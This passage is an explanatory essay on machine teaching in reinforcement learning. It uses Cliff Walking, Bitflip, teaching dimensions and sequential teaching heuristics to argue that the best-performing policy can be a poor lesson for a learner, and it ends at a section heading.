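# Why the best performance can be a poor lesson in reinforcement learning, and how a teacher can choose better states

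## What does a learner take from watching an expert act?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts step by step to collect as much reward as it can. The agent can learn by trial and error or by watching someone who already does the task well, which researchers call imitation learning or learning from demonstration. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces imitation learning back to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands. Imitation is attractive mainly because it is faster than trial and error, which can take thousands or millions of steps. Most of the research examines how the learner should interpret demonstrations of good play, while a smaller body of work examines what the teacher should show.

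Walsh and Goschin introduce this question with a game of billiards in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012). A good player thinks one shot ahead and leaves the cue ball where the next shot will be simple, so a beginner who studies such a player sees mostly easy shots. The beginner can't position the cue ball as well and will face difficult shots that the good player never demonstrated. Walsh and Goschin offer this as an intuition and did not measure it, but the same reasoning applies to any task in which acting well now prevents difficulties later.

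### A grid with a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a much smaller game from the Gymnasium software library of practice tasks, illustrates the vocabulary. Its board has 4 rows and 12 columns. The player starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for each move, except that a move onto the cliff loses 100 points and puts the player back at the start. In the map below, x marks the cliff, G marks the goal, and the arrows show the best route.

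```
row 0   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   →  →  →  →  →  →  →  →  →  →  →  ↓
row 3   ↑  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  G
```

The state is the cell in which the player stands, and there are 37 of them, because nobody can remain on the cliff and the game ends at the goal. The actions are up, down, left and right. A transition is the step from one state to the next that an action brings about; in the standard version of this game the same action in the same state always has the same result. The reward is the number of points for that step, here −1 or −100. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the player can expect from there on. (Many tasks also discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1. The sums here leave that out.)

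The performance-optimal policy, which collects the most expected reward, goes up once, right eleven times and down once, for a total of −13. No other route from the start does as well. Halfway along, above the fifth cliff cell, the player's state has a value of −7. Stepping down from there would lose 100 points, and the walk from the start would lose another 13, for a total of −113.

The state distribution of a policy is how often the policy visits each state. *IL-SOAR* (2025) gives a common formal definition, d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^h · P(the policy is in s after h steps), where the sum runs over all steps h and earlier steps count more. The performance-optimal policy never visits the 24 cells of the top two rows, so their weight is zero under this definition or a plain count of visits. A second demonstration from the same start would be identical to the first.

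### Four things a learner may be after

Suppose a learner watches the expert make this run once. How much it gains depends on what it wants to know.

A learner may take only the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning pairs each state in the demonstration with the expert's action there, and trains a policy to choose the same actions. The run supplies 13 such pairs. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the training objective as the average mismatch between expert and copy over the states that the expert visits. The expert never visits the top two rows, so a copy that would walk in circles there can still get a perfect score. A learner can generalise to those rows. Eleven of the 13 demonstrated moves go right, which is a decent rule for the upper rows until the last column, where it pushes the player into the wall. An exact copy never reaches the upper rows in the standard game. But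 in Gymnasium's slippery version the player sometimes slides sideways, so the same copy would sooner or later reach a cell for which it has no example, where copying errors tend to build up.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the expert's goal, in the form of a reward, from its behaviour and then computes a policy for that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning why the expert acts as it does, whereas cloning learns only how. It should hold up better when the surroundings change, because the goal can still apply on a new map where the expert's old moves no longer work. But infinitely many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, as Murphy notes. One of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, is a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. In the cliff example, suppose a learner knows how the moves work,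 including the return to the start, and is unsure only about the points. The expert would make the same 13 moves if the penalty for falling were 1 point or a million instead of 100, so the learner can't infer the penalty from them. It also can't tell whether the expert avoided the top rows because they are out of the way or because they are dangerous.

A third learner tries to learn a model of how the world responds to each action. The Gradient describes an apprenticeship algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that begins by estimating transitions from recorded expert runs. With 37 states and 4 actions, the cliff game has 148 state-action combinations to learn. The expert run contains 13 of them, and none of the eleven that lead over the edge. Generalising from the run does harm here, because a learner that has seen "right" move the player one cell to the right eleven times will predict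 the same result from the start cell, where "right" actually leads over the edge and incurs a large penalty.

The last kind of learner builds its own skill through practice and reward. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the best estimate available in the next state. Murphy points out that the steps may come from any source, so the learner can use an expert's run. Suppose a Q-learner trains on the 13 steps with all its estimates starting at 0, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. Every demonstrated action falls to −1 and stays there however often the run repeats, because the next state always has some untried action still estimated at 0 (the last step ends the game, so no future value is added there either). In all 13 cells,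 the learner now rates the expert's move below every alternative, including stepping off the cliff. If the estimates start at −1,000 instead, thirteen replays are enough for the learner to reproduce the expert's path exactly. The results differ because of the learner's initial estimates for actions it never saw, which the run cannot correct. Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy in small tasks like this one, but the proof requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly.

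So an optimal run can teach one learner nearly everything it needs and another very little. Walsh and Goschin illustrate this with a row of slot machines. If the learner knows that exactly one machine is best and only wants to know which, the teacher only has to pull that machine once. If the learner wants the average payout of every machine, the teacher has to pull them all many times. Walsh and Goschin's formula gives about 3,000 pulls in total for ten machines with payouts between 0 and 1, if each average must be accurate to within 0.1 and the overall risk of error is 5 per cent.

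### Three powers of a teacher

A billiards coach has three options that a player in a match does not. The coach can put the balls in an awkward position and play the best shot from there, choose a harder shot when an easy one is available because the harder one is worth seeing, or set up a position and let the learner play from it. A teacher may have one of these options without the others.

Choosing where demonstrations start can make them much more useful to a learner. On the cliff board, the expert can play once from the usual start, once from the left end of row 0 and once from the left end of row 1, each time going right to the last column and down to the goal. The expert plays optimally throughout, and the three runs take 40 moves in total. Together they show a best action in every one of the 37 states, which is all the behaviour cloner needs. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning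 Agent* (2023) studies a teacher that can pick any states, one at a time, and looks for the smallest set on which showing the right action forces the learner to act correctly everywhere. This set can be much smaller than the whole board because the learner's policy is linear. It scores actions by a weighted sum of features, so an example in one state also restricts what the learner can do in others.

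After those three runs, the learner that is building a model still lacks much of what it needs. No best action leads over the edge from any cell, so no choice of starting points will show it a fall. To show one, the teacher has to choose the actions as well. It can step off the cliff at once, lose 100 points, and then walk the usual route for a total of −113. This gives the model learner one of the missing facts. But if a learner doing inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert always plays for points, it would wrongly conclude from the same run that there is something valuable at the bottom of the cliff.

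People do change their actions when they mean to teach, though the change can be much less drastic than jumping off a cliff. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, from work dating to 2016) models a teacher whose observer watches a path and updates a belief about the reward behind it. The teacher is more likely to choose a path the more strongly the observer would then believe in the true reward, so it tends to avoid even efficient paths that would fit another reward equally well. In an experiment, 58 participants were given a grid with tiles in three colours, each colour either harmless or worth −2 points. Some were asked to do the task and others to show it to a partner. Those doing the task went straight to the goal. Those showing it wandered over several harmless colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and returned to earlier cells 1.38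 times on average, against 0.10 for those doing it. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for teaching, recovered the true reward better from the paths of those showing the task.

That is good evidence that the choice of path matters to a learner who is trying to learn the goal. It is weaker evidence that teaching requires a sacrifice, because the two groups did not differ in the points they won. Detours over white or harmless tiles lost no points, whereas every extra step on the cliff board loses one.

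The teacher's third power is to put the learner in the states where it needs practice. Left alone, a learner that improves by playing usually trains on the states its current policy visits, which *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) calls the on-policy distribution. How much choosing the states helps depends on what else the teacher controls. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) considers a teacher that can place a Q-learner in any state and set its reward. If the teacher can also replace the learner's action with the right one, one step per state is enough. If it must let the learner choose its own actions, the worst case rises to S(A − 1) expected steps for S states and A actions, or 111 for a task the size of the cliff board. These figures assume an unusually powerful teacher, since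 most cannot set the rewards.

The teacher in this third role does not have to be an expert. Murphy describes asymmetric self-play, a scheme with two policies called Alice and Bob. Alice moves for a set number of steps, then Bob starts from Alice's starting point and tries to reach the state where Alice stopped. Alice earns a reward only when Bob fails, which pushes Alice toward states that Bob cannot yet reach, and Bob then practices reaching them. OpenAI researchers have used the method to train a robot.

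### The claim

The policy that scores best need not be the one that teaches best. Walsh and Goschin say their method aims to be "the best teacher, not the best performer". Besides billiards, they work through a puzzle called Bitflip, in which good play soon runs out of useful situations to show the learner. The best policy can also be the best teacher, as with the slot machine, where the learner needs to see only one pull.

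On the cliff board, the fixed starting point caused the behaviour cloner's trouble, and only the model learner was hurt by the quality of the play itself. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) adds a case in which even a learner trying to infer the goal does better with a weaker performance. The learner tries to match how often certain features of the world appear in the demonstrations, but it does not perceive all the features the teacher does, so two quite different policies can look the same to it. In a small grid example, a learner that watches the optimal policy may adopt one that looks the same to it but earns very little. A slightly inferior policy is a safer lesson there, because even the worst policy the learner could mistake for it earns more. If the learner saw the world exactly as the teacher does, the teacher could simply show it the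 optimal policy.

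## Why does the best play show so few informative states?

The expert leaves out some cells on the cliff board for a reason that applies to many other tasks. The performance-optimal policy heads for states where reward is easy to get and avoids the others, so its state distribution is narrow. A learner gains from a state only if it is still unsure what will happen there or what to do. It soon becomes sure about the few states the expert keeps visiting, and watching the same run again teaches it little about states the expert never enters.

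Experts not only avoid trouble but also pass quickly through the moments that matter most. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined recordings of skilled operators guiding a robot to fit a cap onto a pen. About 90 per cent of the frames showed the easy movement through empty space, and only about 10 per cent showed the final alignment, where most failures happen. The operators almost never got the alignment wrong, so the recordings rarely showed how to correct it.

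An expert may also know something the learner has to find out. *RoboQuest* (2026), a set of ten robot tasks that involve searching and testing, includes demonstrations by programs with inside knowledge of each scene. It scripts these programs to search as if they lacked that knowledge, for example by opening the nearest compartments first until they find the target. A robot that went straight to the target would not show the learner how to look for it.

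### A puzzle with bits

A state is informative if the learner's remaining hypotheses predict different outcomes there. If they all predict the same outcome, seeing it teaches the learner nothing. A common measure of this is Fisher information, which is large when the observed behaviour would be much more likely under one value of the unknown quantities than under another. *ASID* (2024) uses it to plan how a robot should explore.

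Walsh and Goschin use a puzzle called Bitflip to compare optimal play with teaching. The state is a row of bits, each 0 or 1, with bit 0 on the left. The player has two actions. A flip reverses bit 0. A shift moves every bit one place to the right, and a 0 enters at bit 0. But the shift is unreliable, so bit i takes the value of its left neighbour with probability pᵢ and otherwise keeps its old value. The player earns a reward only when all the bits are 1. The learner knows these rules and wants to find out the probabilities.

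The performance-optimal policy flips when bit 0 is 0 and shifts when it is 1. Here is one possible episode with four bits, starting from all 0s.

```
start    0 0 0 0
flip     1 0 0 0
shift    0 1 0 0    bit 1: the shift worked
flip     1 1 0 0
shift    0 1 0 0    bit 2: the shift failed
flip     1 1 0 0
shift    0 1 1 0    bit 2: the shift worked
flip     1 1 1 0
shift    0 1 1 1    bit 3: the shift worked
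flip     1 1 1 1    reward
```

A shift gives evidence about a bit only if that bit differs from its left neighbour. When both are 1, the bit will be 1 afterwards whether the shift worked or not. The policy never shifts while bit 0 is 0, so at the moment of each shift the row consists of 1s on the left and 0s on the right. Only the leftmost 0 differs from its neighbour, and the shift tests that bit alone. Once it has become 1, its neighbour is also 1 at every later shift, so it never returns to 0 and the rest of the episode gives no more evidence about it. (Bit 0 does go back to 0 at every shift, but this is certain to happen, so there is nothing to learn from it.)

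The policy therefore tests each bit until the first success and then stops. If each test succeeds with probability 0.5, this takes two tests per bit on average. The chance of needing more than three tests is 1 in 8, and the chance of needing more than ten is about 1 in 1,000.

How long would a learner have to watch? The following calculation is the author's own, not Walsh and Goschin's. Take ten bits, allow a total error of 0.3 and a failure chance of 0.05, and split both equally over the bits. Each probability must then be accurate to within ε = 0.03, with a failure chance of δ = 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value, gives the number of useful samples that guarantees this for one bit:

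ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(400) / 0.0018 ≈ 3,300

At two useful samples per episode, the learner has to watch about 1,660 optimal episodes. Each episode takes at least 19 steps (ten flips and nine shifts), even if every shift works. With all the probabilities at 0.5, the average is 37 steps, so the whole lesson takes roughly 60,000 steps.

A teacher who could set the row freely would alternate 0s and 1s. Every bit would then differ from its left neighbour, so each shift would give the learner information about all nine uncertain bits, and about 3,300 shifts would give the same guarantee. This comparison overstates the teacher's advantage, because in the actual game the teacher would have to build each alternating row by flipping and shifting.

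Walsh and Goschin argue against the optimal policy by calculation alone. Their experiments compare several teaching methods but don't test them against optimal play. The calculation is straightforward, though, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the noise. In a related puzzle without noise, each bit of the next row depends on one known bit of the current row, and the learner has to find out how. A teacher who can choose the rows needs two examples: any row, and the same row with every bit reversed. With a fixed policy, each new example may differ from the first in only one bit, so in the worst case the number of examples grows with the length of the row.

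This applies to a learner that has to learn the probabilities. A learner that only has to win can copy the expert's two-part rule, and a single episode shows both parts many times.

### More of the same

In Bitflip, the learner eventually learns every probability if it sees enough episodes, because each episode tests every uncertain bit at least once. In other tasks, the expert could play forever without revealing the information the learner needs.

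Engineers have studied this in systems where a controller tries to keep some quantity near zero without pushing too hard. Suppose a position x changes at each step to ax + bu plus random noise, where u is the controller's push, and an observer wants to learn a and b. The controller tries to keep x²/2 + u² small over time. If a and b are both 1, the best controller sets u = −x/2, so the position halves at each step, apart from the noise. The same pushes would halve the position if a were 1.5 and b were 2, because 1.5x − 2(x/2) is also x/2. Watching this controller for longer can't distinguish the two cases, but a few steps with no push soon would. The difference matters for control, because in the second case the best controller sets u to about −0.59x.

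Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, proved that almost every system of this type has the same problem if the observer knows neither how the system moves by itself nor how it responds to the controls. The optimal controller then yields zero Fisher information about certain combinations of the unknowns, however long it runs. Any other controller yields information about those combinations at most in proportion to its regret, which measures how much worse it performs than the optimal one, so a nearly optimal controller reveals very little about them.

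A simpler result covers tasks in which the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts whether an attempt will succeed. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the actions can fit the data just as well as one that uses them. A trained network won't necessarily ignore them, however.

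Experiments with robots that copy demonstrations also suggest that repetition is a poor substitute for new situations. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) trained a robot arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or split among four layouts that needed different reaches. It then tested the arm with objects in positions that appeared in none of the training layouts. The arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. The improvement came from varying the layout rather than from better demonstrations.

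Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of repetition from that of new states more directly. Their ordinary recordings contained an average of 22 frames of alignment per run. In one version, they weighted these frames in training as if there were 88. In another, the operators slowed down near contact and sometimes approached at a slight offset before correcting it, which produced 95 frames per run and a much wider range of positions. Across six tasks, the robot succeeded in 40 of 90 trials with the ordinary recordings, 44 with the reweighted ones and 51 with the slower, more varied ones. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the order was the same when they trained a different robot policy and tested it on the two hardest tasks, with 3, 6 and 11 successes in 30 trials.

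### Rare states and informative states

Not everything the expert avoids is worth showing to a learner. In the ten-bit version of Bitflip, starting from all 0s, the expert visits only 20 of the 1,024 possible rows. It never shifts from a row of all 0s, but a teacher who did so would teach nothing, because the result is all 0s whatever the probabilities are. A shift from a row chosen at random tests 4.5 bits on average, compared with one bit for the expert's shifts. Only the two alternating rows test all nine uncertain bits.

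The same distinction applies to failures, which are scarce in most robot data. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of adding failures to the training of a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. For the first, they collected 140 failures from a robot policy's new attempts in simulation. For the second, they made 140 failures by changing the actions in successful demonstrations from some point onward and running the result to confirm that it failed. Both versions used the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful runs and the same number of training steps.

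Xu and colleagues then measured how much higher the model rated successful actions than failed ones from the same start. The gap was 0.124 with the constructed failures, 0.014 with the fresh ones, and 0.003 with neither. The fresh failures had mostly lowered the model's ratings of all actions, including good ones. A constructed failure shares its opening moves with a success, so comparing the two can reveal which change in the actions caused the failure. That may explain the result, but the researchers built the test cases the same way as the constructed failures, which gave the model trained on them an advantage. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

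Seeking out unfamiliar states has mixed results too. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in states the data rarely covered. They then gave the model 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks, used it to plan actions, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.325 with recordings by a program that sought out states it handled badly, compared with 0.228 with recordings of random actions. But it scored 0.362 with either expert recordings or free play by people, and a mixture of all the sources did best at 0.390.

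Training on human play made the model's predictions more accurate than training on expert recordings did, although half of the test footage was itself human play. Hansen and Wang say the task scores tied because the tasks take place in a narrow part of the state space, so better predictions elsewhere help little.

Ordinary successes can also contain information that failures lack. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well five released world models predict the movement of objects that a robot handles. No model's error was more than 10.4 per cent lower than the error from assuming that nothing moves. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by successes, but that can't be the whole reason, because one model did almost as badly on clips without failures.

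Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained one copy of a model only on recordings in which the robot held an object successfully. For another copy, half of the recordings showed the gripper closing without securing the object. The second copy's error was 18 per cent lower on failed grasps but about 3 per cent higher on successful holds.

Whether a recording helps also depends on what the learner does with it. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts to the training data for the PushT task. A behaviour cloner's success rate fell from 15.1 to 13.6 per cent because it copied the failures. Another learner used the same attempts to improve its world model and then practised inside that model. Its success rate rose from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent on average, but that gain is smaller than the variation between its runs,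 so the harm to the behaviour cloner is the clearer result.

Finally, a state can be informative about something the learner doesn't need to know. Zhaobo Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, worked out when this is so for systems like the one with the unknown a and b, assuming the controller starts with a good approximate model. This depends on whether the unknowns that stay hidden under optimal control would change the best controller. If they would, as in that example, the unavoidable regret over T steps grows in proportion to √T; otherwise it grows no faster than log T. Ignoring constant factors, these are 1,000 and about 14 over a million steps. In one of Liu's examples, an unknown coefficient affects how the system responds but not how best to control it, so a controller loses nothing by never learning it.

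## How does a teacher plan a lesson when it must move from state to state?

The alternating rows make a short lesson, but a teacher inside Bitflip has to build them move by move while the learner watches. It must therefore decide both which states to show and how to reach them. Theorists had worked on the first question for two decades before Walsh and Goschin added the second.

### The smallest set of examples

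Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to teach. Each hypothesis labels every possible example yes or no, and the learner knows that one of the hypotheses is true. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that only the true hypothesis fits. The teaching dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hypothesis that needs the most examples:

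TD(C) = max over h in C of min { |S| : h is the only hypothesis in C that fits S }

The learner may use any method, as long as it never settles on a hypothesis that contradicts an example. Because the lesson has to work for every such learner, the teacher can't rely on a code agreed beforehand with one of them, such as numbering the hypotheses and examples and showing example 17 to mean hypothesis 17.

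Suppose a machine starts only when certain switches are on, and the learner has to find out which of five switches matter. If the answer is 1, 2 and 5, this lesson is enough:

```
switch   1 2 3 4 5
         1 1 0 0 1    starts
         0 1 0 0 1    does not start
         1 0 0 0 1    does not start
         1 1 0 0 0    does not start
```

The first example shows that the machine doesn't need switches 3 and 4. Each other example also turns off one of the remaining switches, and its failure proves that the machine needs that switch. No shorter lesson works, because without a success the machine might need all five switches, and each failure can prove the need for only one. If r of n switches matter, the lesson takes r + 1 examples, or n if they all matter. The teaching dimension is therefore n.

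A single hypothesis can make a whole class look hard to teach. Suppose there are n closed boxes, with a prize in one of them or in none. The teacher can show where the prize is by opening one box, but has to open all n to show that there is no prize. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a class's teaching dimension is at its maximum, one less than the number of hypotheses, removing one hypothesis reduces it to 1.

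### A learner that knows it has a teacher

Opening all the empty boxes seems excessive, because a learner that knows a helpful teacher is choosing the boxes could conclude after one empty box that there is no prize. If there were a prize, the teacher would have opened the box containing it. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) turned this reasoning into a general procedure in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*. It starts with the smallest teaching sets for every hypothesis. In each round, it replaces each hypothesis's sets with their smallest subsets that are not contained in any other hypothesis's sets. When the sets stop changing, the size of the largest one is the subset teaching dimension.

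This dimension is 1 for both the boxes and the switches. No other answer's teaching set contains the first line of the lesson above, so the teacher needs to show only that line. The learner reasons that if the machine didn't need switch 5, the teacher would have turned it off. If the machine may also need some switches to be off, the teacher needs two examples, however many switches there are.

When a learner reasons about the teacher, giving the learner more hypotheses can, oddly, shorten the lesson. Suppose one or two of five boxes contain a prize. To show that only box 1 has one, the teacher must open the other four. Opening only three is not enough, because the same three empty boxes could be part of the lesson for a prize in the remaining box. If the boxes might also all be empty, the lesson for a single prize must include the prize itself. One prize followed by one empty box is then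 enough, since a teacher with two prizes to show would have shown both. The hardest case now needs two examples instead of four.

More seriously, extra true examples can confuse such a learner. Suppose a lamp comes on at setting 1, 2 or 3 and stays on at higher settings, or never comes on. "Off at 1" can serve as the whole lesson for a lamp that comes on at 2, and "on at 3" as the whole lesson for one that comes on at 3. A learner that sees both examples can't tell whether the lamp comes on at 2 or 3, because it has seen a complete lesson for each and both answers fit. A teacher that must move from state to state can hardly avoid this risk, because every step gives the learner another example.

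A stricter condition on teaching, from 1996, requires the learner to still reach the right answer when any other true examples are added to the lesson. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) reports that, when the teacher gives all its examples at once, the scheme that satisfies this condition with the fewest examples is one in which, for any two hypotheses, at least one is inconsistent with the other's lesson. Recursive teaching also satisfies the condition. The learner sets aside the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of the rest, and so on, so each lesson only has to rule out hypotheses that are at least as hard. But *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over whether the condition suits every application. It also lists an open question about the number of examples recursive teaching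 needs. The best proven bound is quadratic in the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples learning takes, and it is not known whether a linear bound always holds.

When outcomes are random, a trusted teacher has a different advantage because it can choose when to stop. A learner that doesn't know it has a teacher needs as many flips to learn a coin's bias as it would alone. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is about 18,400 flips for an accuracy of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. But if the learner knows that the teacher knows the bias, the teacher can stop as soon as the observed average is within ε/2 of the truth. The teacher controls only when the flipping ends, and the learner accepts the average at that point as its estimate. With a fair coin, two flips are enough half the time.

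Walsh and Goschin derive that the expected number of flips then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy requires about ten times as many flips instead of a hundred times as many. Their derivation assumes measurements with normally distributed noise and approximates them by a continuous random motion, but the number of flips grew at the same rate in simulated lessons with a coin. The learner can infer even more if it sees the order of the flips. Suppose it only has to learn which side is more likely, and a coin that favours tails lands heads first. The teacher flips once more and stops, whatever the result. The learner can infer that the coin favours tails, because the teacher would have stopped after the first flip if it favoured heads.

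The two-example lesson for the noiseless version of Bitflip doesn't depend on such trust. For each bit, the learner needs to know what follows when its parent, the bit it depends on, is 0 and what follows when the parent is 1. With n bits, that makes 2n facts. The learner gets half of them from any row and the other half from the row with every bit flipped. If each bit is the parent of only one other, the learner gets only one new fact from a row that differs from the first in a single bit. A fixed policy that visits only such rows therefore needs n + 1 rows, counting the first, or 11 for ten bits.

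### Which states cover the most?

Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even when the teacher can show any example. Each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all the wrong ones. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and such a method would make it possible to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time too. But a simple greedy method comes reasonably close. It always adds the example that rules out the most remaining wrong hypotheses, and its set is larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor.

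*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* treats a learner with infinitely many hypotheses in the same way. In each state s, this behaviour cloner takes the action a with the highest score w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the action's features and w their weights. A demonstration of a in s tells the learner that

w · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b.

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights along a plane through the origin and keeps one side. Most of the cuts are redundant because they follow from others. The feature differences, drawn as arrows from the origin, span a cone, and only the arrows along its outermost edges, called extreme rays, give cuts that aren't redundant. A set of states teaches the whole policy exactly when its demonstrations supply an arrow along every extreme ray.

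In one test, the learner sees a board with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. It should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. The two features are the slot number, with weight w₁, and the number of edges, with weight w₂. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this rule. On the first, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. Picking slot 1 shows that w₂ > 5w₁, so one extra edge outweighs the largest possible difference in position. The second board has a tie, and picking the diamond on the right shows that w₁ > 0. Every other correct choice follows from these two inequalities.

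With two features, the cone has at most two such edges. With three or more it can have any number, and one state may cover several of them, so choosing the fewest states becomes set cover again. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard in general. Its algorithm finds the extreme rays quickly, by solving a series of linear programs, and then chooses states greedily. The result exceeds the smallest set by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. (The paper gives the factor as log(A − 1) for A actions, which can't be exact, since it is zero for two actions.)

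The saving depends on how much a learner can infer about other states from seeing one. A second test has states numbered from 2 to n, and showing a state removes the need to show any state whose number divides it. The smallest teaching set therefore contains every state above n/2, or 22 of the 43 states when n is 44. The algorithm found the smallest set at all twelve sizes the researchers tried, but even the best teacher has to show about half the states.

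### Adding the walk

The teacher in the diamond game can deal any board. On the cliff board, it would have to walk to each cell it wanted to show. Walsh and Goschin define a lesson for this case as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that begins at the task's start state and obeys its rules throughout. Their sequential teaching dimension counts expected steps instead of examples:

TD_S(C, M) = max over h in C of min over π of E[length of the lesson]

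Here M is the task and π is any way for the teacher to choose actions. π need not be a fixed policy, so the teacher can head for one state, show it, and then head for another.

Finding the shortest lesson is NP-hard even when every action has only one possible result. Walsh and Goschin prove this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They turn each city into a state, and each road into a chain of extra states that takes as many steps to cross as the road is long. The learner is told that the reward is zero along the roads, but doesn't know the rewards in the cities. A complete lesson has to visit every city, so the shortest lesson follows a shortest route. A fast method for finding the shortest lesson would therefore also solve the travelling salesman problem quickly.

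They therefore propose a heuristic that handles the choice of examples and the route separately.

```
1. List every step (state, action, reward, next state)
   that the teacher can reach from the start.
2. Until the chosen steps form a teaching set:
       add the step that teaches the most unknown quantities.
3. Until the teacher has shown every chosen step:
       go to the nearest one not yet shown, and show it.
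```

When actions have uncertain results, the nearest step is the one the teacher expects to reach soonest. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) divides the teaching of rewards in a similar way, choosing environments first and then examples within them.

Both stages can make the lesson longer than necessary. A teacher in a corridor might have three places to show: one 3 steps to the left, one 2 steps to the right and one 8 steps to the right. If it always goes to the nearest remaining place, it walks right, then left, then right again, for 18 steps in total. Starting with the place on the left takes 14. The stage that chooses the states ignores distance, so it may choose a remote state that teaches three things over two nearby ones that teach two each. Walsh and Goschin give no limit on how much longer than necessary the lesson can be.

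A learner that reasons about its teacher needs to know about these shortcuts. If it expects the shortest lesson, it may read an unintended meaning into a detour. Walsh and Goschin have both sides use the same approximation so that each can simulate the other, which is a strong requirement and rather close to agreeing on a code.

### Taxi lessons and longer rows

Walsh and Goschin tried the heuristic on a simulated taxi that carries a passenger between two landmarks in opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid. The learner has to find out when each action works. Picking up the passenger, for example, requires the taxi and the passenger to be in the same square. These preconditions are conjunctions, like the rule for the switches, and the possible conditions include a wall on the taxi's right.

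The ideal first example, in which only the relevant conditions hold, may not exist in this world. A passenger waiting in a corner always has walls nearby, so the teacher has to show more successes to teach that the walls don't matter. One teacher showed these successes and then a failure for each necessary condition. The other assumed that the learner knew it had a teacher, so it left out the failures. The table gives the number of steps each teacher needed when the learner already knew the rules for all the other actions.

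| Actions taught | Learner unaware of the teacher | Learner aware of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 20 | 15 |
| Pick up and put down | 23 | 17 |
| Movement | 37 | 27 |
| All | 63 | 45 |

The aware learner's lessons are 25 to 29 per cent shorter. This is a modest gain, since in theory the unaware learner needs n examples to learn a conjunction and the aware learner needs one. The gain is presumably smaller here because both teachers still have to travel and show the extra successes. Adding the second passenger action lengthens the lesson by only two or three steps, perhaps because the taxi is already in position. Teaching everything in one trip saves no steps, though. For the unaware learner, separate lessons for the passenger actions and for movement, each starting in the middle of the grid, would take 60 steps in total, compared with 63 for the combined lesson.

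The table compares two teachers and does not include an optimal taxi driver. Walsh and Goschin argue that such a driver could look arbitrarily bad, because it would show how the corners work only if a corner lay on its route. Whether one does depends on where the passengers are going.

A second experiment used ten-bit Bitflip with movement. Shifts were unreliable for only two of the bits. Again all the contestants were teachers:

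- The slowest teacher tested the uncertain bits together and kept going until it had enough samples to convince any learner. It needed 14,610 steps on average.
- Another tested one bit at a time and moved on once the observed frequency was close to the true probability. It needed 870.
- The fastest tested the bits together and stopped when all the frequencies were close enough. It needed 362.

The fastest and slowest teachers prepared the row in the same way, so the fortyfold difference between them comes from the learner's trust in the teacher's decision to stop. The other two teachers tested bits either jointly or one at a time. When Walsh and Goschin let the teacher set each row directly, testing one bit at a time was faster, because every joint test can push an already accurate frequency away from its true value. Surprisingly, joint testing was faster in the version with movement, even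 though the teacher had to spend every other action on a flip. The actions spent on moving may explain the reversal, but this version also had only two uncertain frequencies to keep in place, which makes joint testing easier. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### When the learner does the walking

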